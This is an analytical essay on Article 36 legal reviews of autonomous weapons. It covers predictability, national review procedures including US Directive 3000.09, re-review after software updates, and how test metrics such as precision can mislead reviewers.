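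Wood's more useful idea is predictable misbehaviour. An anti-radiation missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of search, whether civilian or military. If it hits a civilian source, Wood blames the user, since the missile did what everyone knew it would do. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) extends the argument to autonomous anti-tank weapons, which may attack heavy construction vehicles. Because these errors are fairly predictable, Wood counts them against the particular use rather than the weapon.

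This works when the rule for selecting targets is simple enough for a user to work out which civilian objects will match it. It works less well for image recognition by neural networks. The ICRC warns that these systems have no understanding of meaning or context and make mistakes a human never would. A user can ask whether there are any bulldozers nearby, but cannot check for objects that only the network would mistake for a tank.

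Some lawyers and campaigners would make explainability a separate requirement. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, argues that a legal requirement of "explicability" would rule out certain kinds of system and give national reviewers a basis for scrutiny. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

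If predictability means good forecasts, explainability is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for it. A crew can rely on the 40-metre error without knowing its cause, and people can often explain an event they could not have forecast. For example, engineers may understand perfectly how wind carries a bomb on a parachute, but still not know where it will land if they don't know the wind conditions.

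Explanations matter most when conditions change. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes in a neural network's input can produce chaotic changes in its output, and that typically no formal theory guarantees its behaviour. A test record alone therefore supports forecasts only for conditions close to those tested. If engineers know that a seeker relies on the contrast between a hot engine and cold ground, they can expect it to do worse in a desert at noon before anyone has tested it there. An explanation might likewise have alerted weapon B's testers to the snow. A reviewer can reasonably accept an opaque weapon for a narrow, thoroughly tested use, but has much less reason to accept one for use in varied surroundings.

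Traceability lets investigators reconstruct which data, software version and decisions led to a strike. An ordinary artillery shell leaves no such record but is still fairly predictable, and a complete log does not make an erratic weapon more predictable. Without records, however, nobody can confirm that a fielded weapon runs the software that the engineers tested, or compare the forecasts with what happened. Spazian and colleagues note that an investigation after an attack also has to consider whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated its effects.

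### The task and the user

Wood asks whether a weapon is reliable for a given task when a particular user operates it, and rejects the idea that it has a single reliability score. Even how often a rifle jams depends on where the soldier fires it. It may jam more in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, and more still in a sandy desert, and a sandstorm can change the rate within the hour. A trained marine who clears sand from the breech will also get better results than a novice. For an autonomous weapon, the "user" includes the maintenance crew, the armourers and the people who deal with enemy jamming.

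Predictability depends on the user in the same way. Wood compares a dog that its owner can read easily and a stranger cannot.

The argument is a sound objection to using a general score either to condemn all autonomous weapons or to approve one. It also makes approval harder, because reviewers have to decide before they know which crew will use the weapon, or where, and so have to specify the training and conditions their judgement assumes. The comparison with the dog is limited because the owner's confidence comes from years with the same animal, whereas a software update can suddenly change how a weapon behaves.

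### Predictable to the user but not to the enemy

Surprise has military value. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage* lists AI systems' ability to learn to deal with uncertainty in land operations as an advantage, something adversaries will struggle to overcome. Requiring all weapons to be predictable might seem to give up this advantage.

A weapon can be predictable to its user without being predictable to the enemy, because a forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. The user of a loitering munition knows its target profile, its search area and when its fuel will run out, while the enemy does not. The munition could even choose its route at random, so that the enemy cannot tell when it will arrive or from which direction. Its user cannot foresee the route either, but can still be confident that it will strike only certain radars, inside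 a certain area, before a certain time. The law requires foresight about targets and effects, so a random route is acceptable if every possible route satisfies the rules.

Secrecy may not last, however. An enemy who captures a munition and works out its target profile can build decoys, or draw later munitions towards something else. As the enemy gets better at predicting what the weapon will do, the user's own predictions become less reliable. A reviewer should therefore also consider countermeasures by an opponent who knows how the weapon works.

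A system that keeps learning in the field poses a more serious problem because its user may know little more than the enemy about what it will do next. In this case, the military interest in surprise does conflict with the legal need for foresight, and the law makes no exception for surprise.

### The predictability problem and risk thresholds

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "predictability problem" for the risks that arise when people cannot foresee what an AI system will do. The term covers correct outcomes as well as errors. An outcome is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it when the system went into use, even if it followed logically from the way the system works. Taddeo and colleagues argue that design, development and deployment involve too many steps for anyone to account for every source of error. Even a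 system without errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted.

They recommend assessing the human and the machine as a team, and adapting the British safety principle that operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The more serious the decisions a system supports, the less risk its users should accept.

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues see a practical obstacle to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because predictability is a spectrum and no real system is likely to lie at either end. A very unpredictable weapon, or part of one, might be acceptable if its possible effects were negligible. They would therefore assess predictability together with other risks and set thresholds for the combined risk.

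The method starts with a table that rates the risk of a harm as negligible, low, high or extreme, based on its severity and likelihood. Assessors then adjust the rating for the strength of their evidence. A harm with a likelihood estimated at below 0.20 on weak evidence may get the same rating as one estimated at between 0.20 and 0.40 on strong evidence. In the illustrative table, this would raise a "serious" harm from negligible to high. The adjustment suits autonomous weapons well because it counts missing test data against approval.

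The likelihood bands are far too wide for weapons, though. Weapon A, which misses five times in 100, would fall in the same lowest band as a weapon that misses 19 times, and a "serious" harm from either would count as negligible in the table if the evidence were strong. Blanchard and colleagues offer the table only as a starting point and mention continuous scales as an alternative.

The last step is to decide how much risk a community will tolerate, which they call its risk appetite. They suggest a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

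*W* = (*I* × *w*₁) / (*C* × *w*₂)

*I* is how far the weapon interferes with a principle, such as distinction between soldiers and civilians. *C* is how important the competing interest, such as national security, is in the particular case. The two *w* terms are the general weights the community gives to the principle and the interest. If these weights are equal, an interference of 4 against an importance of 2 gives a result of 2, which favours protecting the principle. Blanchard and colleagues do not propose real values, which people might regard as arbitrary. They want a forum of states, humanitarian organisations and others to decide how much risk is tolerable.

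The formula fits the proportionality rule better than the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Proportionality already requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. But Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks whatever their military advantage, so no value of *C* can make one lawful. A risk threshold can help a state decide how much uncertainty to accept about a weapon that its forces can direct at a military objective, but it cannot justify using a weapon that they cannot direct at one.

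## How states run a review, what approval covers and when it must be repeated

Each state decides through its own review procedure how much uncertainty about a weapon it will accept. Two SIPRI papers describe these procedures in detail, five in Boulanin (2015) and nine in Boulanin and Verbruggen's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017). Both record what governments reported doing about a decade ago, so some details may have changed. Neither follows a real weapon through a finished review.

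### From request to decision

In the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden, a weapons review depends on someone inside the defence establishment reporting the weapon. In the Netherlands, the service that wants the weapon starts the review by sending a request to the secretary of an advisory commission. In Belgium, whoever runs the programme must notify the defence ministry's legal department as soon as possible. Sweden requires its armed forces and defence agencies to report every weapon project to the reviewing body. Norway has an extra check when a project goes to the ministry for approval. The papers must show that someone has assessed the project under international law, so a missing review should be noticed before the ministry approves the project.

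The lawyers then receive a file. In Germany it must cover the weapon's intended use, its actual effects, its reliability and any risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended. Where relevant, it also includes medical opinions on the injuries the weapon causes. For weapons with autonomous functions, Boulanin recommends that reviewers also examine independent test reports and the concept of use, a document on how the armed forces plan to use the weapon. The lawyers can read a description of the Harpy's seeker to learn which signals set off a dive, but they need the concept of use to learn whether crews will launch it over open sea or near a city's airport.

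States differ in when their lawyers see test data and how far they can question it. American reviewing officials often attend the tests, particularly when a private company is developing the weapon. They conduct an initial review before formal development and a final one before the first production contract. Swiss lawyers start when project staff draft the specifications, and Switzerland cannot complete a purchase until they confirm that the weapon complies with international law. Swedish reviewers rely on documents from the authority that wants the weapon and is also responsible for having it tested. They can ask for more if the results do not meet scientific criteria or are hard to interpret.

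Dutch reviewers decide case by case whether to rely on the manufacturer's figures, depending partly on their experience with the company. If they want more data, they can ask the armed forces, the manufacturer or a research institute to run further tests. They never accept a manufacturer's assurance that its weapon is lawful. They may accept another government's assessment if that government substantiates it or if they have had good experience with its reviews.

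Early legal access to the design matters more for an autonomous weapon than for a bomb. A lawyer who sees the specifications can ask for a feature that makes the weapon easier to judge, such as a fixed boundary on the search area. Once the design is finished, the lawyer can usually only restrict how the weapon is used. Boulanin adds that some weapons contain so much code that a dedicated team of engineers has to test it during development.

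The person who signs a review may have an interest in its result. In the Netherlands, a working group investigates and drafts an opinion for a commission chaired by the Chief of Defence, who heads the armed forces that want the weapon. The commission decides by consensus, and the defence minister then makes a decision that binds all the forces. Sweden gives the task to a delegation of legal, technical, medical and military experts that is independent of the government. Unlike the Dutch minister, however, the delegation can only advise, and the authority that asked for the review can appeal to the government.

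The Dutch commission has approved very few weapons without conditions. A low number of formal refusals doesn't prove that its reviewers are lenient, because Dutch officials warn the requesting service early so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. In the United States, lawyers who reject a weapon can list corrections that might lead to a favourable review later.

### The American legal review and senior approval

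In the United States, lawyers in each military service review that service's weapons under a policy dating from 1974. Their questions largely match the first two steps of the ICRC's guide. If a precedent is on file, a lawyer may complete the review alone and fairly quickly. For a complex weapon, the lawyer meets the programme manager and sometimes outside experts.

An autonomous weapon also needs the approval of senior officials under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), unless an exemption applies. The department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if the operator only names a type of tank or aircraft. An American version of the Harpy, sent to find any radar of a certain type, would therefore be autonomous.

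Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. "Fielding" means any operational use, so the armed forces cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon a prototype.

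At the first stage, officials mainly examine the design and the plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the design accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that the planned tests are demanding enough given the harm a mistake could cause. The service must also have completed a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, officials check that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, that operators have been trained, that a system is in place to monitor the weapon in service, and that a legal review has been completed.

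The department requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Although "predictable" is not the department's standard, this requirement is close to operational predictability because it covers both the place and the enemy. On its own, though, it would allow a weapon that strikes the wrong thing in five launches out of 100, if the department anticipated that rate. Excluding such a weapon depends on a separate requirement to minimise failures, which the department defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

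Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

These weapons still need a legal review, and staff must document why the exemption applies. The directive does not cover mines at all.

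The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior approvals when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the separate requirement that each service conduct a legal review, so the directive still requires a lawyer's approval before a weapon reaches troops. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision that would require the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers.

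### Whether the 2023 directive still applies

The department first issued the directive in 2012. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise the services, but imposed no major new limits on development. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest.

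On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public statement of the policy. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it.

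The order has led to disagreement about what the new version should change. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. His office lists further questions, including how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces.

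Others focus more on the definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing categories, because people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS wants the department to treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. That would be a larger change, because some targeting software might then need senior approval even if it directs an old missile that nobody regards as autonomous.

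The number of weapons awaiting approval is likely to grow. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners already have deadlines. A compressed test schedule would also affect the legal review, because the lawyers rely on the same test results as the senior officials.

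### What other states ask about predictability

In Britain, a team of lawyers from the army, navy and air force carries out the reviews and gives written legal advice. Before the lawyers sign the advice, the experts they consulted must confirm that it reports their information correctly. A second lawyer then checks the work. The review may be very short when troops need a weapon urgently, or last as long as the weapon's development.

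Boulanin does not describe a separate British approval for autonomous weapons. At the time, the defence ministry used "autonomous" only for systems that understand a situation as well as a human, and no existing weapon met that description. Britain reviewed all new conventional weapons, so the legal review did not depend on the definition. In the United States, by contrast, a change to the definition can determine whether a weapon goes to senior officials.

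None of the five review procedures that Boulanin describes includes predictability as a criterion. For each of seven states, the table gives the review question closest to predictability, based on the two SIPRI papers and the American directive.

| State | Who reviews | Force of the result | Nearest question to predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Service lawyers, plus senior officials for many autonomous weapons | No development or fielding without any senior approval that the directive requires | Will it function as anticipated against an adapting enemy? |
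| United Kingdom | Military lawyers from three services | Formal legal advice | Are its design and intended use lawful? |
| Sweden | Independent delegation | Advice, open to appeal | Do the test results meet scientific criteria? |
| Netherlands | Working group and commission, then the minister | Binding on the armed forces | Does the way it finds targets raise concerns? |
| Germany | Steering group in the defence ministry | Binding unless overruled | How reliable is it, and what risks remain in its intended use? |
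| Switzerland | Law of armed conflict section | Needed before purchase | Does it comply with the law in its intended use? |
| Norway | Armed forces, with an advisory committee for hard cases | Advice that usually carries weight | Would its use lead to indiscriminate attacks? |

Only the American question mentions an enemy who adapts. Reviewers in other states can still ask about countermeasures as part of a weapon's expected use, but the published descriptions do not require them to.

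A review procedure designed for conventional weapons can miss the main difficulty with autonomous ones, as the Dutch approach to reliability shows. Dutch reviewers can consider reliability if someone supplies the data, but they usually don't, because procurement staff already do so to protect soldiers and avoid wasting money. This division of labour makes sense for a rifle, since a jam mostly endangers the person firing it. But an autonomous munition that fails may dive at a bus, so its reliability is a legal question as well as a technical one. Procurement staff might also accept a failure rate because it is cheap and harmless to their own side.

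Germany's requirements suit autonomous weapons better because the file must cover both reliability and the risks that remain. But the German description sets no threshold, so two careful lawyers could read the same file and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Australia has become the main organiser of international meetings on how to review autonomous weapons, though neither SIPRI paper describes it. Its armed forces' Directorate of Operations and International Law convened one of these meetings in Sydney in 2024, which suggests that military lawyers lead the work in Australia too.

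### China, Russia, India and Israel

The two papers also leave out China, Russia, India and Israel. Russia and Israel have said that they review weapons. China and India have been sceptical of such reviews, and China is particularly sceptical of relying on them for autonomous weapons.

The Russian and Israeli statements show little more than that some procedure exists. An outsider cannot tell from them who makes the decision, whether the lawyers see test results, or whether they have ever refused a weapon. This matters for the Harpy, which Israel makes and other countries can buy. A buyer will need the manufacturer's test data or its own trials to conduct its own review. When the United States exports a weapon, it can pass on some information from its review, which partly solves this problem.

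### Approval for a particular use

A favourable review covers a weapon only in the context of use that the reviewers considered. If they approve a munition for attacks on air-defence radars over the sea, the armed forces cannot rely on that approval to use it against vehicles in a town. The munition is the same, but the reviewers have not assessed what it will do there.

Under the American directive, a modified weapon falls outside its earlier approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. The directive also requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, operator training and approval. A commander who takes a munition somewhere new therefore has to ask whether the approval still applies, even if the crew follow their instructions exactly.

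Reviewers can turn this context into instructions by attaching conditions to an approval. Boulanin suggests limits on how long and where a weapon may operate, and against which kinds of target. In the Netherlands, such conditions go into the operating instructions or into directives from the Chief of Defence. Belgian reviewers recommend changes to training and doctrine, for example on firing distance or use in confined spaces.

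A condition works only if the user can tell whether it is met. Approving the imaginary weapon B for bare ground only would work, because a crew can see snow before launch. But suppose engineers trace the failures to a pattern of light that only the weapon's neural network detects. A rule against launching when that pattern is present would identify the failures accurately, but the crew could not follow it because they could not see the pattern. The reviewers would need a broader condition that the crew can check, such as a ban on use in winter, even though it would rule out many launches that would have succeeded.

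Germany's reviewers ask whether the armed forces could use the weapon lawfully in a sufficiently broad range of meaningful operations. This prevents a reviewer from approving a poor weapon by attaching conditions so strict that troops would never use it. It also discourages the state from buying a weapon that commanders would be tempted to use outside the approved conditions as soon as a war became difficult.

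That temptation is the weak point of conditional approval. Reviewers finish most of their work before fielding, and commanders then apply the conditions under pressure. The published procedures provide for written instructions but describe few ways for reviewers to check whether anyone follows them. In the United States, the review may consider user feedback after fielding. If that feedback includes where crews launched the weapon and what it hit, the lawyers can check whether it is still being used as they approved.

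### Software updates and new data

Weapons have always changed in service. When an army fits a new warhead to an old missile, someone decides on the change, orders the parts and installs them, which gives the lawyers a clear occasion to review the weapon again. A software change can't be seen from the outside and may reach every weapon in the force overnight.

States use different tests for when to repeat a review:

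- Switzerland reviews an existing weapon again if a modification alters its performance or intended use.
- Britain reviews weapons that the armed forces modify for a different use.
- Belgium can reopen a review when new information might affect the advice.
- Norway reassesses a project if circumstances change significantly, and reviews existing weapons when it takes on new legal obligations.
- The Netherlands can require a new review after a fixed period, as a condition of approval.

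The British test, as described in 2015, may miss an update that leaves the intended use unchanged. Suppose engineers retrain a munition's image-recognition network to find the same tanks in the same desert. The new version finds more tanks but also starts to mistake one kind of water truck for a tank. A reviewer who looks only at intended use would have no reason to repeat the review. The Swiss test would catch the change, but only if someone measured performance again. Belgium's rule would catch it once someone reported the mistake, possibly after a strike.

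The Department of Defense has different rules for repeating tests and repeating approval. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. Only a system that differs substantially from the approved one needs new senior approvals, before development and again before fielding. This seems sensible, since officials cannot personally examine every correction to a display. However, the rule depends heavily on the word "substantially", which the department's directive does not define. A service can ask the working group whether a particular weapon needs approval.

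Some of the testing rules suit conventional software better than neural networks. The department asks testers to look for new "operating states", such as searching, tracking or attacking, and for changes in how a weapon moves from one to another. If an update allowed a munition to go straight from searching to attacking, the testers would have to examine the new path and might have to repeat the operational tests on the whole system. But retraining a network may change which objects the munition attacks without adding a state or a path. In the water-truck example, the munition still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order, so the testers can find the error only by testing the new version on enough trucks.

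If reviewers compare each update only with the previous version, twelve minor changes could produce a very different weapon without any single change seeming substantial. The American rule, as written, avoids this because it requires comparing the modified weapon with the one officials approved. To apply it, the armed forces have to keep the approved version and its test results, and run the same tests on the current version. Without those records, reviewers are likely to compare each update with the one before it.

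A new enemy decoy, like a software update, can make the forecast behind an approval wrong. Under the department's rule, expected countermeasures may require a new approval, but the rule refers to modified versions of a weapon. It is unclear whether an unmodified munition needs a new approval when an enemy introduces a new decoy. A separate rule at least requires the service to watch for changes in the operating environment and to test again where necessary.

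Frequent updates make all these rules harder to apply. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, American officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But monthly updates would produce twelve versions of one weapon a year, while Sweden's delegation was conducting two or three reviews a year for the whole country. Reviewers cannot treat every version as a new weapon. They can agree in advance which changes need only a standard set of tests, such as a correction to a map display, and which require another review, such as a new type of target or a retrained network.

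### Weapons that learn in the field

A weapon can learn in two ways. In the first, the munitions record data during operations, but their software doesn't change. Engineers at a base use the data to train a new version, then test and install it. Each version stays fixed while in use, so reviewers know what they have approved and can compare it with the next version. This makes review possible, though the workload may be heavy.

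In the second case, the software changes while the weapon is operating. This undermines the rules on repeat reviews, because nobody decides to modify the weapon, so nobody reports a modification. Two munitions from the same batch may also learn different things and behave differently a month later. Reviewers could then learn little about one by testing the other, and the version the lawyers approved might no longer exist.

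Reviewers could approve limits on the weapon's behaviour instead of the exact behaviour. Engineers could fix the search area, operating time and list of permitted targets in a part of the system that learning cannot alter. The munition might then learn a better search pattern, while its user could still foresee where and when it might strike. This works if every strike within those limits would be lawful, but it fails if learning affects how the weapon recognises a permitted target. A fixed list that includes "tank" gives no protection once the network has changed what it classifies as a tank.

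Where learning can alter target recognition, the soundest course under the existing procedures is to freeze the software before each mission and treat retraining as a modification. A state that wants to let recognition change during a mission would have to show reviewers how the weapon could behave after those changes, as well as how it behaved when tested. None of the national procedures in the two SIPRI papers explains how to do that. The American directive requires monitoring of changes in data inputs and use, which helps detect problems after the weapon is fielded but cannot help predict them beforehand.

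### Self-review and secrecy

Critics of Article 36 object that states judge their own weapons and that outsiders cannot check the judgement. Reviewers may face considerable pressure to approve a weapon, because the armed forces may have spent years and large sums on it by the final review. Early reviews reduce this pressure, because a design is easier to abandon than a finished weapon.

Separating reviewers from buyers also helps, and several states do this to some extent. Sweden separates them most, through an independent delegation. In Britain, peer review by a second lawyer guards against one lawyer's mistakes, but both work for the defence ministry.

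Access to review records varies between states more than general criticism of their secrecy suggests. The United States classifies its records, which contain military secrets and companies' proprietary data. Dutch officials can see their country's review opinions only on a need-to-know basis. Belgium does not classify its records but restricts access to them in much the same way. Germany decides on access case by case. In Sweden, anyone can request the review delegation's decisions and other documents that are not classified.

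States have strong security reasons to keep test data secret. An enemy who learned that a munition misses a quarter of its targets over snow would know when to move its radars, and details of the target profile would help it build decoys. States may also hesitate to share test results for fear of liability. These reasons are weaker for the review procedure. A government can disclose who reviews a weapon, what evidence they require and what triggers a new review without revealing how any weapon performs.

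Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled their compendium partly to encourage this kind of openness, and also to help states without a procedure set one up. A uniform international procedure has met with more resistance. The British military lawyer Justin McClelland, whom Boulanin cites, argues that it would make it harder for each state to build legal review into its own way of buying weapons. The American lawyer W. Hays Parks likewise thought that having a review programme mattered more than its form. Their argument is reasonable for committees and signatures, which can differ without affecting a review's conclusion, but less convincing for evidence, since a weapon's failure rate over snow does not depend on which country buys it.

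Australia has promoted exchange through meetings of experts. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarises the second meeting, which Colonel Damian Copeland chaired in Sydney. The meeting brought together governmental and non-governmental experts from eight states, including Norway and New Zealand. The first took place in Sydney a year earlier.

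Australia and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security held the third meeting in Geneva in March 2025. According to Copeland and Liivoja's report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the meeting was meant to improve state practice through voluntary sharing. The national presentations focused particularly on autonomous weapons and other equipment that uses AI. Participants also discussed what the ICRC, civil society and academics were doing to support national reviews.

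Such a meeting can help a state that has no procedure or has never reviewed a neural network. Officials can compare when they bring in lawyers, what they ask engineers for and how they handle updates. The meeting does much less to address the criticism that states judge themselves. Participation is voluntary, so states with the weakest procedures can stay away, and a presentation about a procedure does not show how well a government applied it to a particular weapon.

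States that buy a weapon may be able to obtain more evidence about the seller's review. The Dutch commission gives weight to a foreign government's review if that government is willing to substantiate it. A seller that wants a quick sale therefore has a reason to share evidence in confidence, and the buyer's lawyers can check it against their own tests. This lets one government check another's work, but only for weapons it is buying.

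## How a legal question becomes a test, and how many trials it takes

Whether a munition can distinguish military objects from civilian ones is a clear legal question, but engineers cannot test it until someone decides which objects to use, in which surroundings, and how many mistakes would be too many. *New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson, 2012) suggests involving lawyers before testing, so that they can name the points that concern them and engineers can turn each one into something measurable. This could also help when a weapon's workings are secret, because lawyers can set criteria without knowing how the weapon meets them.

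Requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, subjective or untestable, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). A precise requirement can also be wrong. Suppose designers don't want people to set off an anti-vehicle mine, so they set it to explode under a load of 150 kilograms. Backstrom and Henderson cite research on the force people exert on the ground when they run. An eight-year-old boy who weighs 30 kilograms exerts 146 kilograms running downhill, and a barefoot nine-year-old girl who weighs 40 kilograms exerts 167, so the mine could kill her even if it met its specification in every test.

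An imaginary loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars, much like the Harpy, will serve as the example from here on.

### What the munition does in place of a person

Reviewers can begin by listing what the weapon does without a person. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) names four basic functions of a weapon system: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A weapon may perform only some of these by itself. Many guided munitions move and detonate on their own, but a person chooses the target. Samsung's SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its trigger is not autonomous. The radar munition performs all four functions after its crew launches it.

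Damian Copeland, who chaired the 2024 Sydney meeting, concludes in *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)* that the traditional review is insufficient for autonomous weapons because it does not examine in detail the rules on conducting attacks. Copeland would add a "functional review" of the functions that those rules regulate.

According to a 2024 post in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, reviewers identify the legal rule and the standard of compliance for each function, describe where the weapon will perform it, and collect performance data. They then assess the legal risk, decide how much human control is needed, confirm who is responsible, and note any problems of reliability, predictability or explainability. In March 2024 Copeland wrote that the Australian Defence Force had added this process to its review guide and would try it out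 over the next 12 to 24 months.

For the radar munition, the first part of the analysis might define "civilian emitters" as transmitters such as weather radars, airport radars and the radars of merchant ships.

| What the munition does | Legal rule | What testers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a set area for a set time | Its effects must be limited as the law requires | How often it leaves the area or flies too long, including under jamming |
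| Decides whether a signal comes from a military radar | Attackers must verify targets and direct attacks at military objectives | How many radars it recognises, and how many civilian emitters it mistakes for them |
| Dives at the source | The attack must be directed at a specific objective | How far from the source it lands |
| Breaks off when ordered | Attackers must call off an attack that becomes unlawful | How often it obeys, and how quickly |

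Proportionality is missing from the table because the munition does not search for civilians near the radar. In 2012 Backstrom and Henderson knew of no weapon that searched for civilians near its target. The commander therefore has to judge proportionality before launch, and the reviewers should exclude areas where nobody can make that judgement.

The second row also covers only part of what the law requires. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in several stages. The commander has already narrowed the pool by choosing an area and a list of radar signals. If the list wrongly includes a radar that airports also use, the munition may match every signal correctly and still attack an airport. Testing the munition's software would not reveal this mistake, so someone has to check the list separately.

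### The context of use

Copeland proposes testing the weapon in hypothetical scenarios that fit its normal or expected use, with variations in terrain, weather and the tactical situation. Sanders and Copeland (2020) note in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that if the weapon fails in some of these scenarios, reviewers can restrict its use accordingly.

How useful the results are depends on which scenarios are tested. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told a 2018 meeting that autonomy works only within a technology's "design space", the context its engineers intended. Outside this space the technology soon becomes unpredictable. Hagström also thought it unrealistic to control for every such space and impossible for an autonomous weapon to be perfectly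 predictable.

Limiting what the weapon may attack can simplify the context. Backstrom and Henderson suggest that a commander could restrict automatic target recognition to a short list of objects that are clearly military by nature, such as military vehicles and radar sites. The machine would then not have to determine whether soldiers are using a civilian building. But "radar sites" is too broad for the example munition because many radars are civilian. The reviewers need to specify the military radar types, the civilian emitters the munition may encounter, the size of the area, the flight time, and the expected jamming and decoys.

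### Why a good test score can mislead

American guidance names several measures. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that instructions and manuals state what the department requires, while guidebooks supply the detail. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions. Test plans must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall:

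- Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct.
- Precision is the share of positive classifications that are correct. For the munition, this is the share of its attacks that are aimed at military radars.
- Recall is the share of the military radars present that the munition recognises, also called the detection rate.

Suppose the munition has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, so it mistakes one civilian emitter in 100 for a military radar. Engineers test it against 100 military radars and 100 civilian emitters. The armed forces then plan to send it to an area with two military radars and 200 civilian emitters, in large enough numbers to attack everything it classifies as a military radar. The figures for the area are averages over many such operations.

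| | Test | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Military radars | 100 | 2 |
| Civilian emitters | 100 | 200 |
| Correct attacks | 95 | 1.9 |
| Wrong attacks | 1 | 2 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | 49% |

The munition works equally well in the test and the operation, but about half of its attacks in the operation are wrong because civilian emitters outnumber radars by 100 to one. Its accuracy is higher in the operation because it correctly ignores 198 civilian emitters. A lawyer who saw only the accuracy figures would conclude that the munition was slightly safer in the operation than in the test.

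Precision can be calculated for any area. If *R* is the number of military radars, *C* the number of civilian emitters, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *dR* / (*dR* + *fC*)

This munition's precision stays at 95 per cent or above only if there are no more than five civilian emitters for each radar. The reviewers could make this limit a condition of approval, provided commanders have some way to count the emitters.

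The same formula shows that an example from Backstrom and Henderson is incomplete. They compare a munition that must explode 95 per cent of the time to an autonomous weapon that fires at an unlawful target once in every twenty times. The comparison is right only if 95 per cent is the share of attacks that are correct. If a munition has a 95 per cent detection rate, one in 96 of its attacks is wrong in the test and about one in two is wrong in the operation.

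Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the munition more selective, but it will then miss more radars. Backstrom and Henderson imagine that experience has shown a 90 per cent match with a known target type to be reliable, and ask what to do about an object that matches by 81 per cent. Suppose a stricter setting lowers the radar munition's false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and its detection rate to 80 per cent. On average, the operation would then produce 1.6 correct attacks and 0.2 wrong ones, so precision would rise to 89 per cent. But one radar in five would survive and could guide missiles at friendly aircraft. A looser setting may be acceptable if a person independently checks each target before the munition attacks.

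### Choosing a threshold

None of this guidance sets a limit on wrong attacks. The manual requires testers to define criteria for an adequate test, such as how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the place of use. It gives no figure for either, and no minimum for accuracy, precision or recall. Directive 3000.09 asks for "sufficient confidence". Copeland's functional review requires reviewers to identify a standard of compliance but lets them decide what it should be. Backstrom and Henderson write that target recognition may need a very high level of statistical confidence, while a tracer bullet may need little.

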